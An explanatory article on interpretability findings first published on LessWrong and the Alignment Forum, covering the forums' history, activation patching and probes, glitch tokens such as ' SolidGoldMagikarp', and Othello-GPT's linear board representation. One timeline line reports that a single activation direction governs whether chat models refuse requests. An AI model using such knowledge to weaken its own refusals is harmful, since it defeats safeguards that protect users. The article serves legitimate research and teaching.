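# Interpretability findings first published as LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts

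## Research forums and the basic terms of interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings are learned from data. Nobody writes down its rules, so researchers have to work backwards from those settings to learn how it reaches an answer. Between 2020 and 2024, several of the field's best-known results first appeared as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, without formal peer review. Some, but not all, of the posts later became papers on the preprint server arXiv or at conferences.

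Many people on both sites worry that advanced AI systems could end up with aims their makers did not intend, and looking inside a system is one possible way to find out. Neel Nanda, who wrote or co-wrote many of the posts, made this case on the podcast AXRP (2023). He thought mechanistic interpretability was a promising and fairly rigorous way to understand these systems, without claiming it was the only one. He also argued that people who study something this complex need a few things they actually understand to build on.

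### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded LessWrong in March 2009 as a community blog about rationality, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He added essays from an earlier group blog, Overcoming Bias. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019), activity fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared the site dead, and a team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt it on new software in 2017. The same team, which took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, built the Alignment Forum. It announced a beta version on 10 July 2018 and officially launched the site on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum wiki. The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015.

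The Alignment Forum's team intended it to serve some of the functions of a journal. In *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, they wrote that journals or conferences might once have been the best choice, but that they now preferred a forum for its immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality". They equated this rating with peer review, though it relies on users' votes. They did not have interpretability much in mind. When they asked 34 early users what they wanted to read, theoretical alignment research scored 4.4 out of 5 and machine-learning research 4.2, and none of the eight categories named interpretability. A reader later complained in the comments that the recommended reading had nothing on interpretability.

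Anyone may open an account on LessWrong and write about almost anything. A moderator reviews a newcomer's first post or comment before it appears, as the site's lead administrator explains in *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, and newcomers who write about AI face a higher bar. Moderators put rejected submissions on a public page, without the username, so that readers can question their decisions. Approved users can publish immediately, but early in 2026 the team added rules that apply to them too, described in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put text that a language model wrote or substantially edited into marked blocks, and software rejects posts that score too high on an automatic detector, a check that posts from 2020 to 2024 did not have to pass.

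The Alignment Forum is much more selective. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members, who could post and comment without review. People were usually invited only after several existing members had shown enthusiasm for their work, and working professionally on AI alignment did not guarantee membership. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts directly. A submission appears on LessWrong immediately, and the administrators decide within three days whether to publish it on the Alignment Forum too. If they reject it, they give the author at least one sentence of explanation. Lively discussion among members on LessWrong counts in a post's favour.

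The two sites share a database and user accounts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, explained how posts move between them in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018). Everything on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, and Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. Under the rules in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, anyone could comment on the LessWrong copy of a post, but only members could comment on the Alignment Forum copy. This let specialists hold a focused technical discussion while outsiders read along and debated on LessWrong.

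Karma is the score that readers' votes produce on both sites. Votes count for more when they come from users whose writing has received more upvotes, and anyone can cast a "strong" vote on something they feel strongly about. LessWrong shows two totals for a cross-posted piece, one from all voters and one from Alignment Forum members, while the Alignment Forum shows only the members' total. The standard advice is to upvote whatever one wants to see more of. LessWrong comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so a reader can reward an interesting argument and still mark it as wrong. Posts had no agreement vote when the guide appeared. A high score on a post therefore shows that readers valued it, but not that anyone reran the experiment. Any scrutiny came mostly after publication, in comment threads and in a yearly review of old posts.

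### What counts as a forum debut

A finding has its forum debut when a post on either site gives the first full public account of it, including the method and evidence. A post that only advertises a paper does not count. For example, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) is a study of a fast way to locate a behaviour inside a large language model. Kramár and colleagues later posted its abstract on the Alignment Forum with a link to the paper, but this was not a forum debut because the paper came first.

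Some cases are less clear. *Attribution Patching*, a long technical write-up by Nanda, appeared on both his own website and the Alignment Forum. It came out of an unfinished project at the AI company Anthropic, which he tidied up in his own time. He also posted his result on an Othello-playing network in both places. These posts should still count, because no paper had reported the results and the forum was where other researchers could question them in public. The 2024 post on how chat models refuse requests previewed a forthcoming paper, but it also counts because readers had the central result and could start testing it before the paper existed.

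### From a sentence to a direction

An example from Nanda's write-up can illustrate all the basic terms. GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is given the unfinished sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Both the model and a competent reader continue with "Mary".

Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list of 50,257 items, and the model receives these instead of letters. This sentence has fourteen tokens, including the comma. Each space is part of the token that follows it, so the exact expected answer is " Mary", with the space in front.

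Each token then picks out a row of 768 numbers from a large table, and those numbers start off the computation at that token's position. Every number the model goes on to compute while processing the sentence is an activation. (The settings fixed in training, known as weights, are the same for every input; activations change with the input.) GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and has twelve layers. A layer reads the 768 numbers at a position, computes something, and adds the result back:

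new x = x + f(x)

Here x is the vector of 768 numbers and f is the layer's learned function. The attention heads in each layer can also fetch information from earlier positions, which is how anything about "John" can reach the final word "to". The running vector x is called the residual stream. Each token position has one, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. Larger models have wider streams. For example, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) examines a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

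After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each of the 50,257 tokens. Each comparison gives a score, or logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Nanda gives a difference of about 3 between " Mary" and " John" for this kind of prompt, so the model assigns " Mary" about twenty times the probability of " John", since e³ is roughly 20.

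A direction is a vector in the space of activations that stands for one concept or behaviour. The example already contains one. Write u(Mary) and u(John) for the stored vectors of the two names. Leaving aside a rescaling step just before the output,

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = x · (u(Mary) − u(John)),

where the dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and summing. The vector d = u(Mary) − u(John) is thus a direction for "Mary rather than John". The further x lies along d, the more strongly the model prefers " Mary", and adding c times d to x raises the preference by c times the squared length of d. No single one of the 768 numbers needs to mean anything on its own. This direction follows from the way the model produces its output. That a network also keeps directions for facts about the world, or for a tendency such as refusing requests, is a hypothesis, and experiments have to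 support it case by case.

### Reading a property and changing it

Suppose somebody wants to know whether the model keeps track of who is giving the bag away. One approach is to read the property off the activations with a linear probe. The researcher runs the model on many sentences, saves the residual stream at some layer and position, and labels each saved vector by hand or by rule: 1 if John gives the bag, 0 if Mary does. The probe is a small classifier that computes

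p = σ(w · x + b),

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training picks the direction w and the offset b that best match the labels. If the probe then does well on sentences it has not seen, the property is present in x in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A probe's success does not show that the model uses the property. The researcher chose the property and trained the classifier, and the procedure doesn't involve the model's own output. Teaching material from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, notes that a probe needs predefined labels and that its results may not reflect how the model does the task it was trained on. In the example, a probe on the position of the second "John" would succeed before the first layer had done anything, because the starting vectors for "John" and "Mary" differ. A non-linear probe is more flexible, so it may also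 compute the property itself from information that the model never combines.

nostalgebraist's "logit lens" avoids training a classifier. It takes the vector from a middle layer and puts it through the model's own output step, as if the remaining layers did not exist, to see which token would win. That removes the trouble with hand-picked labels, but it is still a way of reading, and nostalgebraist warned that it shows only some of the information in the activations.

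To find out what an activation causes, a researcher has to change it and observe the output. Ablation removes part of the activations, for instance by setting the output of one attention head to zero or to its average over many inputs. Addition puts an extra vector, often a multiple of some direction, into the residual stream during the run. Patching copies an activation from one run into another. In each case the input and the weights stay the same, so any change in the output is due to the researcher's alteration. A probe cannot show causation this way because it does not change the run.

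Patching needs a pair of prompts. Nanda's "clean" prompt is the sentence above. In the "corrupted" one Mary gives the bag away, so the right answer becomes " John". He runs the model on the clean prompt and stores all the activations. Then he runs it on the corrupted prompt, and at one chosen layer and position he overwrites the residual stream with the stored clean version and lets the run continue. The quantity of interest is

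effect = (logit difference with the patch) − (logit difference without it).

A large positive effect means that this one vector was enough to pull the answer back towards " Mary". Repeating the procedure over twelve layers and fourteen positions takes 168 runs and produces a map of the effects. In the early layers, the effect is concentrated at the second subject, where the two sentences differ. Around layers 7 and 8 it shifts to the last token, "to", where the model produces its answer. A probe could easily miss that shift, because layers add to the stream and need not erase what is there. The giver's name is probably still legible at its old position in layer 10, even though changing it there no longer makes much difference.

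Nanda argues that finding an activation sufficient to restore the answer is much stronger evidence than finding that removing it makes the answer worse. That seems right, since removing any of many components degrades the output, including components that have nothing to do with names. Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. When researchers ablate certain heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the name to the output, other heads compensate.

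Interventions also have limits. The map shows where the information about the giver goes, but little about what the model computes from it on the way. It also leaves out whatever the prompts have in common. *How to Think About Activation Patching* (Nanda, 2023) describes a model as an enormous mass of circuits, many of them active on any given input. Circuits that recognise English, or detect that a name should come next, do the same thing in both sentences, so the comparison doesn't reveal them. A single pair of prompts also gives a noisy result. About 1 point of the 3-point gap reflects a fixed bias involving the two names, which cancels only when the researcher averages over pairs with the roles swapped. Terminology adds some confusion. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation"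 as other names for patching.

Probes and interventions work best together, with the probe used to find a candidate direction and the intervention used to test it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used both on the Othello network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They read the board state with a linear probe, then changed the network's play by adding and subtracting vectors.

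### The main cases, 2020 to 2024

- August 2020: nostalgebraist posted the logit lens.
- August 2022: Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted a reverse-engineering of a small network that had learned modular addition.
- December 2022: Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions.
- 2022 or early 2023: Nanda published attribution patching, a fast estimate of what patching would show; Kramár and colleagues date it to 2022, and he posted an excerpt on LessWrong in June 2023.
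- February 2023: Rumbelow and Watkins reported tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave erratically.
- March 2023: Alex Turner and colleagues redirected a maze-solving network by changing its activations.
- March 2023: Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, reported that a linear probe could read the board after all.
- May 2023: Turner and colleagues steered the text of GPT-2 XL by adding a vector to its residual stream.
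- April 2024: Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction governs whether chat models refuse a request.

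## Anomalous tokens found by prompting deployed models

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave erratically, usually because it was rare or absent in the training text. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described more than a hundred of them in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* and believed that this failure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not been documented before. They had spent two months on the work at SERI-MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and published two more posts by 14 February 2023.

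Like medical case reports, the three posts can show that a phenomenon exists but not how common it is, and they are weak evidence about its cause. Rumbelow and Watkins found most of the anomalous behavior by prompting models that OpenAI already offered to the public. They couldn't look inside those models, so they couldn't probe or patch them.

### How the strings turned up

Rumbelow and Watkins were looking for a way to find the prompt that makes a model most likely to produce a chosen output, not for faults. Researchers do something similar with image classifiers. They start with random pixels and adjust them in small steps until the network's score for "goldfish" is as high as possible. The resulting picture shows what the network has learned to classify as a goldfish.

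Text is harder to optimize than images because a token, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly. But each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, can change gradually. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore adjusted embeddings, with penalties that kept them close to those of real tokens.

The method depends on related tokens having nearby embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins found that they often do by running k-means clustering on the whole vocabulary. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats the last two steps. Many clusters made sense and reappeared when the procedure started from different random centres.

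They then looked up the real token nearest to each cluster's centre, where one would expect a typical member. They kept getting the same few strings, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and these rarely even belonged to the cluster in question. Their first guess was that these tokens had the shortest embeddings, which turned out to be wrong. Their second guess was that many of them lay close to the mean of all the embeddings,

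c = (1/50,257) Σ eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the embedding of token i. This was right for GPT-J, an open model from the research collective EleutherAI that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. There " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.063 from c, while the average token lies 1.003 away.

A token close to c can easily be the nearest token to many cluster centres. A cluster's centre is the average of its members, so the differences between them largely cancel out, and the centre tends to lie closer to c than the members do. A token almost exactly at c may then be nearer to that centre than any of the cluster's members are.

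### What happened when models had to repeat them

Web searches turned up little about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as " reception". It seemed unable to repeat most of the other strings at all. They couldn't control ChatGPT's settings, and it changed from day to day, so they moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 for following instructions. They used twelve slightly different prompts to ask it to repeat each string.

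Some replies were evasive, such as "I can't hear you" or a claim that the user was not authorised. A few were insults, such as "You're a jerk" in response to "StreamerBot". Often the model gave a wrong word, such as "dog" for " DevOnline", or a different glitch token that it refused to repeat when asked. Sometimes it spelled out letters unrelated to the string. Rumbelow and Watkins chose the examples in the post because they were odd, but they also published the results for their first 73 tokens so that others could reproduce them.

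The replies also varied at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next token. At 0, the model should always take the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always give the same reply. But requests for " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed, but did not test, that several logits were so close that rounding errors decided which was highest.

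To look beyond the strings near the centre, they asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It repeated all but a few thousand. They then gave those to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, and it failed to repeat 374. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website", which is a reasonable response to a fragment that almost never appears alone. They classed the other 133 as "truly weird", and later additions brought the published list to 141.

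That is about 0.3% of the vocabulary, but the figure is not a failure rate. Rumbelow and Watkins used judgement to separate the confused tokens from the weird ones, stressed that the tokens differed in degree, and kept finding more. The screen used only two models and one kind of request, so its results can't be used to estimate the failure rate in other models or in ordinary use.

A comparison with ordinary strings made the existence of the failure much harder to doubt. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, gave three open models a few examples of copying and then a new string to copy:

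| Model | Glitch tokens copied (of 85) | Ordinary words (of 100) | Nonsense strings (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

The nonsense strings served as a control for whether the models had difficulty with strange text in general. These strings were also unfamiliar, but a tokenizer splits a random string into short, common pieces. The models copied those without much trouble, so the difficulty was with particular tokens.

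### Where the strings came from

In the third post, Rumbelow and Watkins traced many of the strings to their sources. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " Adinida" and " Smartstocks" were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post ever larger whole numbers. Ten tokens came from the game Kerbal Space Program, and a larger group from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and related tokens came from the page code of an online shop. " petertodd" and " gmaxwell" apparently refer to two Bitcoin developers. A later post, *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, gives a source for every GPT-2 string that Rumbelow and Watkins had left unidentified, except "?????-" and "?????-?????-".

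On 14 February 2023, the day of the third post, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to the first one saying that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. The strange replies continued in the OpenAI playground, where users could run GPT-3 models directly. The problem also persisted in the newer GPT-4. In June 2023, the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the model read that string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

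### The under-trained-token explanation

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokens had played very little part in training, so the model had not learned what to do with them. They called this a possible, partial explanation, but it is now the accepted one.

Developers build a tokenizer before they train the model, often using different text. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text into a new piece, then repeats the merging step tens of thousands of times. A username can earn its own token this way if it appears often enough. Willison reports that the Reddit user davidjl123, the likely source of the token " davidjl", made 163,477 posts on r/counting. If the developers then leave those pages out of the model's training text, the token stays in the vocabulary but almost never appears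 in training.

Merging also explains why, as Rumbelow and Watkins had noticed, one glitch token is often part of another. The tokenizer keeps every intermediate piece, so " TheNitrome" stays in the vocabulary even if nearly every occurrence in the text is merged into " TheNitromeFan".

The effect on the embedding depends on how the model is built. Many models have one table of embeddings for reading tokens and another for producing them. In such a model, a token's input embedding e learns from the text only in training steps where the token occurs. In every other step it can only shrink, through a common procedure called weight decay:

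e ← (1 − ηλ)e

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If a token never occurs in training, its embedding either keeps its random starting value or shrinks towards zero, and the later layers never learn to handle that embedding.

Rumbelow and Watkins could not check this for GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released its embeddings. More than a year later, Land and Bartolo, both at the AI company Cohere, turned the explanation into a detection method and ran it on open models (*Fishing for Magikarp*, 2024).

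For models with two tables, their measure is simply the length of the input embedding, and short embeddings are suspect. Some models, including GPT-2, use one table for both purposes. In those, every training step makes the tokens that never occur less likely as outputs, which pushes them all in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of some tokens that they already knew to be unused, and called the result u. They then ranked the other tokens by

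distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖),

which is close to 0 when e points the same way as u.

They next tried to make the model repeat each token in the most suspect 2% of the vocabulary, leaving out those that can't appear in normal text. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

Land and Bartolo checked their suspicion measures, which flag unusual embeddings, against training statistics for the open model OLMo v1.7. The measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. Of all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed the repetition test, and 175 of those were among the 2% ranked most suspicious. (Their main results give 178 for the same model.)

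Some of their results for other models fit the explanation too:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 / 999 | 0.20% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built on its own training data | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from OpenAI's | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
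| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from OpenAI's | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokenizer, but OLMo has about eighteen times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. The tokenizer was built on the text GPT-NeoX trained on, while OLMo trained on different text. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp", which gave the phenomenon its name, is severely under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, the model it was introduced with.

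These are still correlations, and the models differ in other ways. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) the paper provides more direct evidence that the token itself causes the failures, using a repair method. The same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways, so they replaced each failing token with a sequence of normally working tokens that spells the same string, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In one example, a model given "fortawesome" as a single token described a fort-building game, though it correctly described an icon library when the words had a space between them. Replacing the token restored the relevant answer.

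Across ten models, the replacements fixed 85% of the failing tokens on average. This figure slightly overstates the evidence that the tokens themselves caused the failures, because Tang and colleagues searched for the best replacement for each token, and their tests included spelling and counting letters, which shorter pieces may make easier. But accuracy at copying text word for word also rose, from 39.5% to 65.7%, on a sample of failing tokens in five models.

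### What the explanation leaves open

Under-training is a much better explanation for why a model can't repeat a string than for what it produces instead. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of their many thousands of GPT-3 completions contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the models repeat without difficulty. They could not explain this frequency and found nothing like it in GPT-2 or GPT-J.

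EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* found that the odd replies of OpenAI's Instruct models resembled those of the base models they were made from, closely enough to match several Instruct models to their base models. This is evidence that the replies are not just noise. Something from the original training must shape them, although nobody has shown why it should produce insults or religious language.

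The tokens also fail to different degrees. One commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp II* observed that GPT-3 still associated " gmaxwell" with Bitcoin and "SpaceEngineers" with space and engineering, but associated " attRot", an obscure variable from Kerbal Space Program, with gods. The first two probably appeared a few times in GPT-3's training data and the third hardly ever, but this is a guess without access to that data.

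The position of the embeddings, which had prompted the investigation, varied between models. Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens close to the centre in GPT-2 Small and GPT-J, but farthest from it in GPT-2 XL. There, the twenty farthest tokens lie between 3.32 and 3.34 from the centre, against an average of 1.84. One might expect such similar distances if training had barely distinguished the vectors. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that different starting values might explain the difference between models, but they had no training records to check.

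### How common the failure is

Land and Bartolo confirmed under-trained tokens in all 24 open models in their main results, from 6 in Jamba v0.1 to 3,161 in Google's Gemma 2B. These tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. They considered their test strict because some tokens that passed it could still cause errors. Their method needs the model's weights, but known bad tokens can carry over to closed models with the same tokenizer. They found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens.

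Other researchers have looked for faster ways to search a vocabulary for anomalous tokens. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of suspicious embeddings, much like those the forum authors had found by accident. GlitchProber looks for unusual attention patterns and activations in the middle layers, and GlitchMiner uses gradients to find the tokens that make the model's next-token prediction most uncertain. *AnomaLLMy* (2024) presents an automated search for closed models and applies it to GPT-4.

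The estimate depends heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues asked each of their ten models to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and they called a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tests. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary met that definition. Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026 such tokens, about forty times the number that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. The two versions are not identical, but most of the gap must come from the tests. Models don't receive words as single letters, so they can miscount the letters in a familiar word. Between 15% and 29% of the flagged tokens failed only the counting test, and some of those that failed the spelling test are probably ordinary tokens too. Land and Bartolo's figures are therefore a better guide to the kind of failure that Rumbelow and Watkins reported.

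Newer models with public weights still have such tokens. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, summarised an exploration of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. Later in 2025, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reversed the original reasoning by using the lengths of embeddings in OpenAI's open-weight model to infer what text the company had trained on, including phrases from adult websites. A reader objected that many other things affect an embedding's length, and that weight decay has the expected effect only in certain designs. Land and Bartolo had run into the same difficulty with GPT-NeoX, where unused embeddings were not close to zero because weight decay affected only tokens that occurred in the current step.

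There is much less evidence for the latest closed models. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they did not test those models. For GPT-6 they cite a user's bug report about endless repetition. For Opus 5 they cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post in which the trigger is an ordinary English phrase. Several readers could not reproduce the effect. Neither source identifies an under-trained token. Only the companies that built these models can measure their embeddings, so outsiders again have to rely on individual transcripts.

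## Reading the board state of an Othello-playing transformer

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Its weights are public, and a short program can compute the true state of the board after any list of moves, so researchers can check what they read from the model's activations. They have used it to argue about whether networks store information as directions in activation space, and whether a network trained only to continue sequences builds a model of the process that produced them.

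### A model that sees only moves

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A move can change the colour of discs far from where the new disc lands, and the same disc can change colour many times during a game.

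Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only on lists of moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022, presented at ICLR 2023). Each token is one of the 60 squares that a player can fill. The network has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and it never receives the board, the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues generated 20 million training games by picking legal moves at random, so the model had to learn which moves are legal rather than which are good. They trained a second version on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games.

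On games held back from training, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues retrained the model without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The retrained model made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

### Linear and nonlinear probes for colour

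Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong at the best layer, not much better than their best result of 26.7% on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer, which can combine its inputs nonlinearly, got only 1.7% wrong. On the random network it got at least 25.4% wrong, so it was probably not working out the board by itself from traces of the moves.

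To find out whether the model used this information, they edited it. They chose a board B′ that differed from the real one in a single square, and adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe reported B′:

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit in the fourth layer and every later one, because later layers also draw on activations that still reflect the old board. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on B′, and counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

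Over 1,000 test boards, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Over another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the model can't have seen such boards in training.

Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, that it uses this representation, and that the representation appears "nonlinear in an essential way". The last point worried interpretability researchers because many of their methods look for directions in a network's activations. These methods could miss much of what a network computes if it uses some other kind of code.

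### Mine or theirs

Nanda was suspicious of the gradient-based edits because he thought that someone who understood a model should be able to change it with much simpler tools. In March 2023 he spent a weekend on the problem, starting with activation patching, and noticed that some neurons fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded when D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player whose turn it was, whichever colour was to move. It also seemed to require that C0 be empty (he numbered the rows from 0). These three squares lie on a diagonal, so this pattern makes C0 a legal move.

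He then trained linear probes for colour on black's turns and white's turns separately. Each probe was almost perfect on its own player's turns, and the two were nearly negatives of each other. The model had a direction for each square that represented whether the disc belonged to the player to move, rather than whether it was black.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained an eight-layer model of their own and compared the two ways of labelling the squares. The table sets their accuracies beside those of Li and colleagues, converted from error rates:

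| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, colour (Li and colleagues) | 78.1% | 79.5% | 79.4% | 78.4% | 76.9% |
| Nonlinear, colour (Li and colleagues) | 88.7% | 92.5% | 96.6% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| Linear, colour (Hazineh and colleagues) | 75.7% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| Linear, mine or theirs (Hazineh and colleagues) | 90.8% | 94.8% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

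With the new labels, the simplest kind of probe does at least as well as the nonlinear one did with the old labels.

Nanda learned afterwards that two researchers had already debated whether the model represented the board linearly. As he understood it, Chris Olah, a leading researcher on circuits in neural networks, had predicted on record that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was nonlinear. Olah's prediction turned out to be right, and Wattenberg later co-wrote the paper version of Nanda's result.

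### Why a linear probe misses colour

The reason is easiest to see with numbers. Take a square that holds a disc, and write m = +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and m = −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Write s = +1 if black is to move and s = −1 if white is. The colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then c = m × s:

| To move (s) | Owner (m) | Colour (c = m × s) |
|---|---|---|
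| Black (+1) | Mine (+1) | Black (+1) |
| Black (+1) | Theirs (−1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Mine (+1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Theirs (−1) | Black (+1) |

Suppose that the four cases are equally common. Then m and c both average zero, and the average of their product is

E[m × c] = E[m² × s] = E[s] = 0,

because m² is always 1. So m and c are uncorrelated. By the same argument, s and c are uncorrelated too.

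Suppose the model stores m and s as two directions and nothing else about this disc. A linear probe for colour can only compute w₁m + w₂s + b, and no choice of weights gets all four combinations of m and s right. The usual training procedure gives w₁ = w₂ = b = 0, so the probe outputs a probability of one half every time, even though the model has stored m perfectly. If the probe is trained only on black's turns, s is always +1 and colour equals m, which is why Nanda's separate probes worked.

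A nonlinear probe gets round the problem easily. If ReLU(z) means z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, then

m × s = ReLU(m + s) + ReLU(−m − s) − 1

for all four cases. Two hidden units are enough to work out the colour, and Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had a hidden layer of exactly this kind. Nanda guessed that the probe had learned something similar, though he didn't take it apart to check.

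A linear probe for colour gets 75% to 80% of squares right partly because many squares are empty, which is easy to read linearly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the rest of its accuracy needs no knowledge of flipped discs. Without using the model, he predicted each square from who last placed a disc there and how long ago, as if discs never changed colour. This baseline got about 80% right, while his linear colour probe got 74.5%. A linear probe for mine or theirs reached 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. So the mine/theirs probe reads something that the model must have computed, but the linear colour probe's accuracy doesn't show that it does.

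### What the post corrected

Li and colleagues correctly found that linear probes for colour fail, and later researchers got the same result with their own probes. The model has no direction for colour that a linear probe can find. It was a mistake, however, to infer from this that the model represents the board nonlinearly. Colour is a nonlinear function of the activations, but ownership and whose turn it is describe the board just as completely, and the model represents the board linearly in those terms. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this switch as a change of variables.

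Nanda's results also supported the claim that the model uses its representation of the board. He took the residual stream after layer 4 and reversed the sign of its component along the mine/theirs direction for one square. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The edits were imperfect. A newly legal move's log probability might rise from about −11 to −4 (roughly 0.002% to 2%), while moves that had been legal all along were near −2 (14%). Nanda tried only a few cases, had to adjust the strength of the edit in some, and called this the weakest part of his investigation.

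The later paper, which Nanda and colleagues published at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2023, filled that gap. Andrew Lee ran all its experiments. They added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at every layer, instead of reversing a sign. On 1,000 test cases, this left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding a vector thus worked as well as gradient descent, which is good evidence that the directions match what the model uses.

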